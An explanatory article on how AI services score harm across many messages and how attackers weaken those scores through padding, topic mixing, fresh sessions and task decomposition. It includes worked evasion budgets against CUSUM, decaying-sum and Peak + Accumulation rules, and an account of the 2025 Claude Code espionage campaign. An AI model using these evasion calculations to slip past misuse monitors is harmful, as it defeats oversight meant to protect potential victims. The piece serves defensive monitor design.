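# Padding, topic mixing and fresh sessions: how attackers weaken cumulative harm scores, and which scoring designs hold up

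## What is a cumulative harm score, and how do attackers exploit it?

A cumulative harm score is a number that the operator of an AI service computes from several messages to estimate whether the sender is working towards something harmful. In services built on large language models (the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants), the simplest safeguard is a classifier that judges each request separately and either allows or blocks it. A service that uses a cumulative score keeps evidence from earlier messages, combines it with evidence from the latest one, and acts when the score passes a threshold.

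The action can be a limit on access instead of a refusal. OpenAI's developer page *Cybersecurity checks* describes automated monitoring for signs of suspicious cyber activity on the company's most cyber-capable models. Past "certain thresholds", OpenAI may temporarily limit access while it reviews the activity.

### Why a service scores more than one message

In a decomposition attack, the attacker splits a harmful task into requests that each look acceptable, submits them separately and combines the answers. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, explain why a better classifier for single requests does not solve the problem. Each piece has matched benign requests, meaning requests from ordinary users for the same capability. Blocking the piece fails those users, while allowing it gives the attacker a necessary part of the task. Because the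 attacker's request can be identical to an ordinary user's, the service needs information from outside the request to tell them apart.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) gives a formal definition. A user with a harmful aim *h* sends sub-requests *q*₁ to *q*ₖ, which together accomplish *h* although no single one does. In the harmful tasks used to build the benchmark, *k* ranges from three to thirteen, with a median of seven. Sun and colleagues add two conditions: the service would refuse *h* if the attacker asked directly, and the attacker's own, weaker model cannot finish the job without the service. The second condition matters for judging defences because blocking requests does little to stop an attacker who can manage without the service.

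Harm can also build up without any splitting. In a multi-turn jailbreak, a user wears down the model's refusals over a conversation until it answers a request it should have refused. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls the turn where this happens the compliance point. A monitor that reads only single replies could in principle catch the jailbreak there, though rather late. A decomposition attack may have no compliance point, because every reply can be unobjectionable.

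### The vocabulary, on an invented conversation

A turn is one user message and the model's reply. A session is the sequence of turns in one conversation, and an account is the identity under which a user opens sessions, often many. The turn score measures how harmful one turn looks, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose a service's classifier typically gives a harmless turn about 0.1, and the service blocks any single turn that scores 0.7 or more. A session has six turns, which score 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5. Five of them are somewhat odd, but none scores high enough to be blocked. If the service also adds up the scores and sets a session threshold of 2.0, the running total goes 0.1, 0.5, 1.0, 1.4, 1.9, 2.4, and the sixth turn triggers the alarm.

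*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) defines the failure that a cumulative harm score is meant to fix. In this failure, the session as a whole violates a policy and every turn scores below the turn threshold, but some score that takes the history into account would cross a session threshold.

The formula or model that turns many turn scores, or a whole history, into one score is the aggregation rule. The main families give very different results on the same six turns:

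| Aggregation rule | How it forms the score | Score after six turns |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Adds the turn scores and divides by the number of turns | 0.40 |
| Maximum | Keeps the highest turn score | 0.50 |
| Plain sum | Adds every turn score | 2.40 |
| Decaying sum | Shrinks the old total (here by half) before adding each new score | 0.94 |
| CUSUM | Adds each score minus a fixed allowance (here 0.2) and never falls below zero | 1.30 |
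| Sliding window | Adds only the latest turns (here three) | 1.40 |
| History-reading model | Reads the conversation itself and outputs one score | Depends on the model |

The figures are not comparable with one another, because each rule needs its own threshold. CUSUM (cumulative sum) is a method from the 1950s for detecting a shift in a stream of measurements. Yan and colleagues set its allowance to the average evidence that harmless conversations produce, so the total stays near zero in ordinary use and climbs when turns keep exceeding that average. Designers also combine rules. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) starts from the highest turn score and adds to it based on the share of turns that look suspicious and the number of different kinds of suspicious phrase. A service can also add a latch to any rule, so that once the score triggers an alarm, the alarm stays on whatever follows.

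Two numbers measure how well a rule and its threshold work. Recall is the share of attacks that the monitor catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations or requests that it flags. Corll's formula caught 534 of 588 attack conversations, a recall of 90.8%, and flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 1.20%. Attacks made up more than 5% of that test set. If a service had a hundred attacks and a million harmless conversations, the same rates would produce 91 catches and about 12,000 false flags. This is why researchers usually set a limit on the false positive rate first and compare recall within it.

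The recall figure also depends on the turn scores picking up some sign of the attack. Corll's turn scores come from matching known suspicious phrases, and he built nearly all the attack conversations from sentences containing such phrases. On two further collections, whose attackers used innocuous language, recall was zero. An aggregation rule can combine weak evidence across turns, but it cannot detect an attack in which every turn scores zero.

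Recall also does not show how late a monitor raised its flag. Pramod and colleagues describe a conversation in which an AI agent (a model that carries out actions through software tools) commits at message 25 to sending a phishing email and mails the stolen data at message 68. A monitor that first flags the conversation at message 71 still counts as catching the attack, three messages after the data was sent. Cumulative rules are prone to late flags because they depend on evidence building up. In the invented session, an alarm on the sixth turn would be too late if the attacker had everything after the fifth. The attack success rate avoids this problem because it measures the share of attacks in which the attacker obtains everything needed.

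A service must also choose its accumulation unit, the set of requests over which it adds up evidence, and most of the trouble with fresh sessions comes from this choice. The unit may be a conversation, an account, a cluster of accounts or all traffic. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* refers to flagging "an account or conversation", so at least two of these units are in use. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tested a wider unit, grouping suspicious requests with similar content across many accounts. Sun and colleagues use the term "linkable group" for requests that a service can tell belong together. One person can control several such groups, and a group can contain requests from several people, for instance when colleagues share an account.

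### Padding, topic mixing and context resets

Padding, or dilution, means adding harmless turns so that the suspicious ones weigh less or drop out of the record. If the user in the invented session adds six harmless turns at 0.1 each, the average falls from 0.40 to 0.25, even though the original six turns haven't changed, but the plain sum rises to 3.0. Whether padding works therefore depends mostly on the aggregation rule.

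Topic mixing, or interleaving, alternates unrelated subjects so that the purpose behind the suspicious turns is harder to infer. A question about a chemical followed by one about ventilation may suggest a plan, but the link is easier to miss when a recipe and some tax advice come between them. Mixing is most dangerous for systems that judge each turn in light of earlier ones, because it can lower the scores of the suspicious turns themselves. Even a rule for combining scores that handles padding perfectly cannot recover evidence missing from those scores.

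One inserted turn can both pad a conversation and mix its topics. Pramod and colleagues built a harder version of their 582 harmful conversations by placing a harmless request, with probability one half, in each gap between two harmful steps. The median task has seven steps, so it gains about three insertions. These lengthen the conversation, which is padding, and separate harmful steps, which may obscure their purpose. A drop in recall on such a test is not enough alone to tell which effect caused it.

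A context reset breaks up the record by continuing the same work in a new session or account, where the score starts from zero. An attacker who splits the invented session in half gets two sessions that total 1.0 and 1.4, both below the threshold of 2.0, without adding a turn or changing a word. The reset an attacker needs depends on the accumulation unit. A new session defeats a score kept per conversation, a new account defeats a score kept per account, and defeating a score kept per cluster requires accounts whose connection the service cannot detect.

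Resets make more work for the attacker. The model in the new session has no access to the earlier exchange, so a person or program outside the service has to carry the results across. Brown and colleagues automated this in their test attack. One model had the full objective and sent narrow tasks to other models with fresh contexts, and a database stored the answers until the first model could combine them.

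### What the attacker can see

Attackers usually do not know the score, the threshold or the rule. In the model that Sun and colleagues use, an attacker learns only whether the service allowed or blocked a request, but may reword requests, add padding, change the order, try again after a block and move any request to a new identity. An attacker who can retry can use the allow-or-block answers to learn which wordings and identities get through.

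Some tests assume a better-informed attacker. Brown and colleagues gave six testers two months with their monitor and let them see its suspicion scores and how it had grouped their requests. Outsiders would rarely see this in a commercial service, so such tests are useful for finding weaknesses, not for estimating how often ordinary attackers succeed. Mishra and colleagues propose that a service explain its interventions to users but withhold its threshold values and how it computes its signals.

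### The espionage campaign of 2025

In the best-known real case, attackers combined decomposition with work spread over many sessions. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly thirty organisations, including technology firms, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

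The operators had built a framework that divided each intrusion into separate technical tasks, such as checking credentials or extracting data. Anthropic wrote that each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". Its shorter public summary adds that Claude carried out the tasks without the full context of their purpose, and that the operators passed the work off as defensive testing by a legitimate security firm. The framework tracked the attack's progress and pooled results from multiple sessions, so no single conversation contained the overall plan.

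Anthropic says that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection, after which investigators spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as they identified them. Persistence is the kind of signal that a cumulative score measures, but Anthropic does not say whether such a score detected the campaign, or over which unit it would have added up the evidence. Brown and colleagues write that Anthropic identified the misuse by "stitching evidence across separate agent sessions". This is a fair description of the investigation, since mapping an operation of that size must have involved joining evidence from different sessions and accounts, but it may not be true of the initial detection. Afterwards, Anthropic said that it was prototyping earlier detection of autonomous attacks and developing new techniques against large distributed operations. Misuse has continued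 since. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas of harm.

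## How far do harmless turns weaken each scoring rule?

Adding a harmless turn lowers some cumulative scores and leaves others unchanged. In the formulas below, *x*ₜ is the score of turn *t*, and the last column gives the effect of inserting one turn that scores zero.

| Aggregation rule | Formula | Effect of one added turn scoring 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | (*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ) / *n* | Falls to *n*/(*n* + 1) of its value |
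| Maximum | *M*ₜ = max(*M*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ) | None |
| Plain sum | *S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ | None |
| Decaying sum | *D*ₜ = γ*D*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ, with γ between 0 and 1 | Falls to γ times its value |
| CUSUM | *G*ₜ = max(0, *G*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*) | Falls by the allowance *k*, but not below zero |
| Sliding window | Sum of the latest *w* turn scores | Loses the score of the oldest turn in the window |

The maximum and the plain sum never fall as turns are added, so padding doesn't weaken them. But the maximum gives one odd turn the same score as twenty equally odd turns, and the plain sum eventually crosses any threshold in a long enough conversation, even an innocent one.

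Real harmless turns usually score a little above zero, which makes padding less effective than the table suggests. A turn lowers a CUSUM only if it scores less than *k*, and it lowers a decaying sum only if it scores less than (1 − γ) times the current total. With γ = 0.9 and a total of 1.4, the padding has to score below 0.14.

Besides scoring turns, a service can track how much information the user has accumulated. The composite score that Mishra and colleagues propose includes an "information accumulation index", a coverage score between 0 and 1. Harmless turns should not lower such a measure, since they do not remove anything the user has already learned. However, the service needs a way to identify which pieces of information belong together.

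### An average cannot exceed its largest turn score

A designer who wants recent turns to count for more might use a weighted average, which multiplies each turn score by a weight, adds the results and divides by the sum of the weights. Corll examined one whose weights rise evenly from 1 for the first turn to 2 for the last. No average of this kind can exceed the largest turn score in the conversation, because replacing every score with the largest one would not lower the average and would make it equal to that score.

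If a service already blocks single turns at 0.7, an average with a session threshold of 0.7 adds nothing, because any conversation that reaches the threshold must contain a turn that the service would have blocked anyway. Corll ran his weighted average on nine attack sequences he wrote by hand. In five of them, every user turn contained a suspicious phrase, yet the averages were between 0.3 and 0.5.

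Lowering the session threshold helps against persistence, but attackers can still dilute the average with harmless turns. With a threshold of 0.3 and suspicious turns at 0.5, the average reaches the threshold only while suspicious turns make up at least 60% of the conversation. An attacker can keep it below the threshold by adding slightly more than two harmless turns for every three suspicious ones.

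The decaying sum is an exponentially weighted moving average divided by (1 − γ). The moving average multiplies its old value by γ and adds (1 − γ) times the new score, so it too stays at or below the largest turn score. With γ = 0.9, the decaying sum is ten times the moving average, so a threshold of 1.5 on the sum is the same test as a threshold of 0.15 on the average. The sum can therefore pass a threshold higher than any single turn score, but it can't exceed ten times the largest turn score.

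### When the harmless turns arrive

If a service recomputes the score at every turn, harmless turns after an alarm can't prevent it but may clear it. For example, four consecutive suspicious turns scoring 0.5 each raise the decaying sum to 1.72, and two harmless turns then lower it to 1.39, below a threshold of 1.5. A service that looked only at the current score would treat the conversation as normal again.

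A latch closes this gap. *THRD* (2026) describes a defence against multi-turn jailbreaks with a strict latch. After the first refusal, the system refuses every later turn without evaluating it. The reasoning is that fresh evaluations would only give the attacker chances to find a follow-up that passes. The drawback is that an innocent user whose conversation triggers the latch by mistake is refused for the rest of that conversation, whatever they write.

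Harmless turns before the first suspicious one don't help an attacker against a decaying sum or a CUSUM, because both start at zero and cannot go lower. Without that floor, fifty opening turns scoring zero would take a CUSUM with an allowance of 0.1 down to −5, and the attacker could then send twelve turns at 0.5 without the total rising above zero. Harmless opening turns do lower an average, and an attacker has to start with them against this rule, because a first turn scoring 0.5 immediately sets the average at 0.5.

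Harmless turns between suspicious ones weaken decaying sums, CUSUMs and sliding windows the most. In a twelve-turn conversation where four turns score 0.5 and the rest score zero, both the decaying sum (γ = 0.9) and the CUSUM (*k* = 0.1) reach 1.5 at turn 4 if the four suspicious turns come first, and at turn 12 if they come last. If they fall at turns 1, 4, 7 and 10, neither score reaches 1.5; the decaying sum peaks at 1.32 and the CUSUM at 1.0.

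Harmless turns can also easily interrupt the rising trends that add extra points. *THRD* adds a penalty when the risk score has not fallen across three consecutive turns, and Corll's formula adds one when scores have risen strictly across at least three. One turn that scores lower than the turn before it breaks either run. However, *THRD* helps counter padding by giving signals from the history full weight when the current turn has the lowest severity, 1, and no weight when it has a severity of 5. A harmless-looking turn therefore does not push the earlier record out of the score.

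### The same attack at three speeds

Suppose suspicious turns score 0.5, harmless ones score 0, and each rule raises an alarm when its score reaches 1.5. The attacker starts with a suspicious message, then sends another every turn, every third turn or every fifth turn. The table gives the turn at which each rule raises its alarm.

| Aggregation rule | Every turn | Every third turn | Every fifth turn |
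|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| Sliding window of ten turns | 3 | 7 | Never |
| Decaying sum, γ = 0.9 | 4 | 16 | Never |
| CUSUM, *k* = 0.1 | 4 | 19 | Never |

The plain sum always raises its alarm on the third suspicious turn, so spacing suspicious turns out with harmless ones delays the alarm but doesn't give the attacker additional suspicious turns. The window does the same until the suspicious turns are so far apart that no ten-turn stretch contains three of them.

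The decaying sum multiplies its total by 0.9 every turn, so with two harmless turns between suspicious ones, the old total is multiplied by 0.729 before the next 0.5 is added. The totals at the suspicious turns are 0.50, 0.86, 1.13, 1.32, 1.47 and 1.57, so the sum first passes 1.5 on turn 16. If only every fifth turn is suspicious, the multiplier is 0.59 and the total levels off at 0.5/(1 − 0.59), or about 1.22, so it never reaches 1.5 however long the conversation runs.

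The CUSUM gains 0.4 at each suspicious turn and loses 0.1 at each harmless one. When every third turn is suspicious, the total rises by 0.2 per three-turn cycle, from 0.4 at turn 1 to 1.6 at turn 19. When every fifth turn is suspicious, the four harmless turns that follow each suspicious one exactly cancel its gain.

The CUSUM looks slightly weaker than the decaying sum in this table, but it does better when only every fourth turn is harmful. The decaying sum then levels off at about 1.45 and never raises an alarm, while the CUSUM gains 0.1 per cycle and reaches the threshold of 1.5 at turn 45. Using the same threshold for both rules doesn't make the comparison fair, and a service would need to tune each rule to the same false positive rate on its own traffic.

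### How much an attacker can do without an alarm

The example generalises to any pattern of turns. Let *h* be the threshold. At each turn the CUSUM changes by the turn score minus *k*, or by something higher if the floor at zero comes into play. After *T* turns it is therefore at least the total of all the turn scores minus *kT*. If no alarm has sounded, the CUSUM is below *h*, which gives

total turn score < *h* + *kT*.

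For the decaying sum, each turn score equals the new total minus γ times the old one. Adding these differences over *T* turns leaves the final total plus (1 − γ) times the sum of all the earlier totals. Without an alarm, every one of those totals is below *h*, so

total turn score < *h* + (1 − γ)*h*(*T* − 1).

In both bounds, *h* limits how much score the attacker can add at once, and the term that grows with *T* limits how much more they can add per turn. In the example above, the per-turn limit is 0.1 for the CUSUM and 0.15 for the decaying sum. Over 100 turns, the attacker's total has to stay below 11.5 under the CUSUM and below 16.35 under the decaying sum. Under the plain sum, it has to stay below 1.5 however long the conversation lasts.

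These limits determine how much padding an attacker needs. The median task in the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues has seven steps. If each step scored 0.5, the plain sum would raise an alarm at the third. An attacker who timed every step perfectly could finish all seven without an alarm by turn 21 under the CUSUM, using fourteen harmless turns, or by turn 18 under the decaying sum. A thirteen-step task, the longest in that benchmark, would take 51 turns under the CUSUM and 42 under the decaying sum.

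Padding takes real effort for a person to type, but little for a program to generate. It therefore matters whether a rule discounts old evidence by turn or by clock time. An attacker can make the evidence fade faster by sending more turns if it fades with each turn, but has to wait if it fades by the clock, because extra turns then have no effect.

For the CUSUM, the speed limit also depends on how far the allowance *k* lies above the score of an ordinary turn. If padding turns score *b* on average, each one lowers the CUSUM by an average of *k* − *b*. If the allowance equals the benign average, as it does in the system by Yan and colleagues, average padding doesn't lower the total, and the attacker has to find turns that score below that average. But with an allowance this low, an ordinary user's total no longer tends back towards zero, so it can reach the threshold by chance in a long enough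 conversation. An allowance somewhat above the average prevents this, but it also lets a patient attacker lower the total with ordinary turns.

Both bounds apply to a single record, so an attacker who opens a new session gets the initial amount *h* again. They also limit scores rather than actual harm, so a dangerous step that the classifier scores at 0.05 uses almost none of the budget.

### Measuring defences by the damage that goes undetected

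Engineers who protect industrial plants have faced a similar problem for years. An attacker falsifies sensor readings or control signals a little at a time, staying close enough to the plant's expected behaviour to avoid an alarm. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) argue in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* that recall is the wrong measure against such an attacker. They assume the attacker knows the detection method and its thresholds and designs a new attack whenever the operator changes a threshold, so recall is zero by definition. They propose measuring how much damage an undetected attack can do per unit of time and plotting it against the average time between false alarms.

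Their analysis of the CUSUM agrees with the bound *h* + *kT*. The attacker's best strategy is to push the total up to the threshold as fast as possible and then hold it there, which permits a deviation equal to the allowance at every later step. A test that judges each measurement separately permits a deviation as large as its threshold at every step. The equivalent in a chat service would be an attacker whose every message scores just below the single-turn limit.

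Urbina and colleagues tried both kinds of test on a room-sized water treatment plant. In 20 undetected attacks averaging 40 minutes each, the attacker sent false water level readings to make a tank overflow. With the single-measurement test, only very low thresholds prevented an overflow, and those caused many false alarms. The CUSUM prevented an overflow with a threshold that produced one false alarm about every 170 minutes. The CUSUM also did better on recorded data from a large working water utility and in simulations of a power grid, except at thresholds so low that false alarms came every few seconds.

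A second experiment shows that the protection a CUSUM gives also depends heavily on the quality of the individual scores. The attacker tried to make the water acidic enough to damage the equipment. The researchers tested the same CUSUM with three different models for predicting normal readings. The attacker eventually succeeded against all three, but needed more than five minutes against the best model and less than three against each of the others.

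Two related papers assume the same kind of attacker. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) compares CUSUM with a chi-squared test, which checks how far each reading is from its predicted value. It tunes both to the same false alarm rate, then tests them against "zero-alarm attacks", which never push the score above the threshold. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) recommends such attacks as a benchmark because they show the worst lasting effect an attacker can have undetected.

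Padding has a direct counterpart in attacks on power grids. In *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid*, Kurt, Yılmaz and Wang (2018) analyse an attacker who alternates between attacking and waiting so that a CUSUM never reaches its threshold. They show that if the total rises by an average of *a* per step during an attack and falls by an average of *b* per step while the attacker waits, the attacker must spend less than *b*/(*a* + *b*) of the time attacking. In their version of the CUSUM, *a* and *b* are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how clearly the readings distinguish an attack from normal operation. In the conversation example, *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.1, so the limit is one turn in five, the pace at which the CUSUM stopped raising alarms.

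Because the threshold does not appear in this formula, changing it affects how long each burst of attacking can last, but not the share of time an attacker can spend attacking in the long run. Kurt and colleagues point out that the strategy works especially well against an operator who sets a high threshold to keep false alarms rare. They also note that readings are random, so an attacker can control the total only on average. An attacker who has to guess how a classifier will score a message faces the same uncertainty.

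Alongside the CUSUM, they run a test with a high threshold on single readings to catch strong bursts whose effect on the CUSUM would fade during the waiting period that follows. A chat service that blocks single turns above 0.7 already has something similar. They add a third test for attackers who keep every reading so close to normal that the CUSUM never rises. This test compares the spread of recent readings (80 in their simulations) with the spread under normal operation.

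The combined detector raises an alarm when any of the three tests does, so it produces the false alarms of all three, and the designer has to raise the thresholds to compensate. Against an attacker who made no attempt to hide, the combination did slightly worse than the CUSUM alone.

The analogy with chat services is imperfect. In a water tank, damage grows with the size of the false reading, so limiting that size comes close to limiting the damage. But a language model can output the most valuable part of a task in the turn that looks least suspicious. Slowing an attack on a plant also gives the plant's operators time to notice that something is wrong, whereas delay helps a chat service only if another person or system is watching for the attack.

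### Peak + Accumulation

Padding can affect only one term in Corll's Peak + Accumulation formula. He designed the formula for a proxy, a program that sits between an application and a language model and inspects every request. The proxy relies on matching phrases because calling a second model to judge each request would add 100 to 500 milliseconds, cost money and give attackers another model to manipulate.

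Each category of suspicious phrase has a weight between 0.3 and 0.5, and a turn's score is the sum of the weights it matches, up to 1. The conversation score, also capped at 1, is

highest turn score + 0.45 × share of turns with a match + 0.15 × (number of different categories − 1) + bonuses.

The proxy blocks the request if the score reaches 0.7. There are two bonuses, one of 0.2 for the rising trend described earlier and one of 0.7 for sending nearly the same message repeatedly. Corll works through three conversations of four turns each:

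| Turn scores | Highest score | Share term | Variety term | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.41 | Allow |
| 0, 0.3, 0, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.88 | Block |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.95 | Block |

A weighted average would give the third conversation 0.5 and let it through.

Harmless turns don't change the highest score or the variety term, so these two set a floor for the total. They do dilute the share term, because it is an average. If six harmless turns came before the third conversation, the share would fall to four in ten and the total to 0.68, just under the threshold. The second conversation has a higher floor, 0.65, because it contains two categories of phrase, and its two suspicious turns would need seventeen harmless ones around them to bring the total under the threshold. A conversation that matches three of the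 four phrase categories has a floor of at least 0.7, so padding cannot bring its total under the threshold.

The formula gives the least protection when every match comes from one low-weight category. If the highest score is 0.3, at least eight in nine turns must contain a match for the conversation to reach the 0.7 threshold. If fewer than eight turns match, a single harmless turn keeps the conversation below it.

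Corll's formula missed 54 of the 588 attack conversations. In 39 of them, too few turns matched, and all the matches came from one low-weight category. The other 15 opened with harmless turns that diluted the share term before the scores began to rise. Corll had built 100 conversations with such openings, so the formula missed 15% of them. Nobody had chosen the amount of padding to defeat the formula, and an attacker who did so would presumably escape more often.

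Recall depended heavily on the multiplier for the share term. When Corll tried different multipliers on separate data, recall rose from 77.4% at 0.375 to 89.8% at 0.400, while the false positive rate rose only from 1.11% to 1.19%. Recall rose sharply because a conversation in which every turn matches a category with weight 0.3 scores 0.3 plus the multiplier, so all such conversations reach 0.7 together when the multiplier reaches 0.4. At a multiplier of 0.6, recall was 95.9% and the false positive rate was 1.51%.

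The jump is probably that sharp partly because of how Corll made the attacks. He knew of no public collection of real multi-turn prompt injections, so he extracted 5,529 sentences from a public collection of adversarial prompts and assembled nearly all the conversations from them according to a few patterns. Many of the attacks therefore have nearly identical scores. Real attacks would vary more, so recall would probably change more gradually.

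The false positive rate is better supported, since 10,000 of the 10,066 harmless conversations came from real ChatGPT users. All 121 false positives were among these, typically role play, creative writing or discussions of what AI systems can do. However, this sample excluded any conversation with a turn marked as toxic, so unfiltered traffic might produce more false positives. Another 60 of the harmless conversations each contained one suspicious phrase among three or four harmless turns. The formula correctly allowed all of them, but it would also allow an attack with the same scores.

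The formula detected none of the attacks written in innocuous language, and dilution did not contribute to this. The attacks came from SafeMTData, a collection of gradual jailbreaks, and from a collection of social engineering attempts.

### SafeDream

Yan and colleagues tested SafeDream on the same SafeMTData collection and caught 89.7% of the attacks. SafeDream differs from Corll's system mainly in how it scores a turn. It runs the conversation so far through Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, and reads the model's internal activations just before the model replies. A small trained network converts those activations into a risk score *r* between 0 and 1. Unlike Corll, Yan and colleagues trained their system on other conversations from the same collection, which makes the gap between the two systems look larger than it would be against unfamiliar attacks.

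SafeDream adds up the log-odds of the risk scores instead of the scores themselves, using a CUSUM whose allowance is the average log-odds of harmless conversations. The log-odds of a score *r* are log(*r*/(1 − *r*)), so a risk of 0.5 gives 0, 0.9 gives about 2.2 and 0.1 gives about −2.2.

Padding can weaken a log-odds score more than a score between 0 and 1. When turn scores cannot go below zero, one harmless turn can take at most *k* off an ordinary CUSUM. But log-odds fall towards minus infinity as *r* approaches zero, so a single turn that looked almost perfectly safe could cancel any amount of earlier evidence. SafeDream prevents this by clipping risk at a minimum of one in a million, which stops the log-odds from going below about −13.8.

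Even with the clip, a harmless turn can lower the total a lot. Yan and colleagues do not give the benign average they subtract. If it were −3, which corresponds to a risk of about 5%, a turn with a risk of 50% would add 3 to the total, and a turn at the clip would subtract 10.8, enough to cancel 3.6 such turns. If the clip were at a risk of 1%, a harmless turn could subtract at most 1.6, and an attacker would need about two of them for each suspicious turn. But an innocent user's total would also take longer to return to zero after an odd message.

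However, an attacker may find it hard to produce a turn that scores so low, because SafeDream computes each risk score from the whole conversation up to that point. A harmless message that follows several suspicious ones may still score higher than it would alone. Yan and colleagues did not test this with padded attacks. Conversations in their main benchmark, XGuard-Train, have about five turns, and those in SafeMTData average fewer than nine, which leaves little room for padding.

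Their results on three collections of multi-turn jailbreaks follow. Lead is the average number of turns by which the alarm precedes the compliance point, the turn where the model complies.

| Collection | Recall | False positive rate | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGuard-Train | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 turns |
| SafeDialBench | 91.8% | 6.6% | 1.20 turns |
| SafeMTData | 89.7% | 8.0% | 1.06 turns |

In every collection, five classifiers that judged each turn separately raised the alarm after the compliance point on average, with false positive rates between 11.5% and 23.8%. TARS, a method that retrains the language model itself, had false positive rates between 4.2% and 5.9%, lower than SafeDream's, but gave at most about half a turn of warning.

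A false positive rate of 7.9% would be far too high for a service with millions of conversations, though part of it may come from the difficulty of the test. Yan and colleagues had another language model write the harmless conversations on the same topics as the attacks, so that the system could not succeed by recognising topics. Everyday traffic should contain fewer harmless conversations that resemble attacks this closely.

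Removing the CUSUM from SafeDream raised false positives on XGuard-Train from 7.9% to 13.8%, but it also raised recall from 88.7% to 93.8% and the lead from 1.11 to 1.49 turns. In these short conversations, the CUSUM mainly filtered out noise, but it also made SafeDream miss some attacks and catch others later. Much of the early warning came from a separate step that runs when the total nears the threshold. SafeDream simulates eight hostile and eight harmless continuations of three turns each, and raises an early alarm if the two groups diverge enough. Without this step, recall fell to 75.4% and the lead to 0.53 turns.

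Yan and colleagues shuffled the order of the turns and measured how well the component that models changes between turns could still separate attacks from harmless conversations. Its performance fell from 0.908 to 0.633 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Much of the signal therefore lay in how one turn followed another. An attacker who pads the conversation or mixes topics by inserting unrelated turns disturbs that sequence, and a better rule for adding up the scores would not restore it.

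## What does it cost to keep old evidence?

A plain sum and a maximum resist padding because nothing a user writes later can lower them. For the same reason, one odd message counts against an honest user for the rest of the conversation. This causes false alarms, which become more frequent as conversations get longer. Designers let evidence fade mainly to limit these false alarms.

Suppose a service flags a conversation when any turn's score reaches a limit, and each harmless turn has a 0.5% chance of reaching it by mistake. If these mistakes are independent, a harmless conversation of *n* turns goes unflagged with probability 0.995ⁿ, so the service flags 4.9% of harmless conversations at 10 turns, 39% at 100 and 63% at 200. Real mistakes tend to cluster, since someone writing a crime novel may set off the classifier in every chapter while most users never do. Clustering lowers the share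 of conversations flagged but concentrates the flags on certain kinds of users.

A plain sum can raise a false alarm even when no turn is unusual. With a threshold of 1.5, the alarm goes off at turn 75 if harmless turns average 0.02, and at turn 15 if they average 0.1.

### Most alarms are wrong when misuse is rare

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calculated how false alarms affect a monitor that looks for something rare. His example is a small computer network with 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. If the monitor catches both intrusions and gives a false alarm on one in 100,000 harmless events, about 66% of its alarms are correct. If it gives a false alarm on one in 1,000, only about 2% are correct, because there are about 100 false alarms and only two real ones.

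Recall has much less influence. At the lower false alarm rate, cutting recall from 100% to 70% reduces the share of correct alarms only from 66% to 58%.

Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms, so he relied on studies of people who supervise power stations, paper mills and large ships. He concluded that most operators would have lost all faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. This helps attackers, because staff who are used to false alarms look less closely at real ones.

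Attacks made up 5.5% of the conversations in Corll's test and 81.5% of those flagged. He took the 81.5% as a sign that his phrase patterns were specific enough for production use, but the share of correct flags falls when attacks are rarer. With the same recall and false positive rate, it would be about 7% if one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, and 0.75% if one in 10,000 were.

This gets worse as conversations get longer. The next table shows results for the earlier rule with a 0.5% chance of error per turn, assuming that one conversation in 10,000 is an attack and, generously, that the rule catches every attack.

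| Turns per conversation | Harmless conversations flagged | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9% | 1 in 490 |
| 100 | 39% | 1 in 3,900 |
| 200 | 63% | 1 in 6,300 |

For half the alarms to be correct, the rule could flag only one harmless conversation in 10,000. If each conversation has 100 turns, that means roughly one mistake per million turns, and the rule makes 5,000 times as many.

A service could run a slower second check on only the flagged conversations before acting on them. If one conversation in 10,000 were an attack, a second check that confirmed 90% of the attacks flagged by Corll's formula and 1% of its false flags would raise the share of correct flags from 0.75% to about 40%. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes, and role play may well cause errors in both.

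In *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, the operator faces a dilemma because acting on every signal is expensive when attackers are rare, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. The paper analyses "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond.

### Raising the threshold as the conversation grows

The simplest correction to a plain sum is a threshold that rises with every turn. Suppose it starts at 1.5 and rises by 0.05 per turn. The total for a harmless user who averages 0.02 per turn falls further below the threshold over time, while the total for an attacker who scores 0.5 per turn from the start crosses it on the fourth turn.

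However, the attacker can now benefit from harmless opening turns. After 100 turns averaging 0.02, the sum is 2.0 and the threshold is 6.5, so the attacker can send nine turns at 0.5 before the tenth sets off the alarm. A CUSUM with an allowance of 0.05 prevents this because its score cannot fall below zero, so early harmless turns can't offset later harmful ones.

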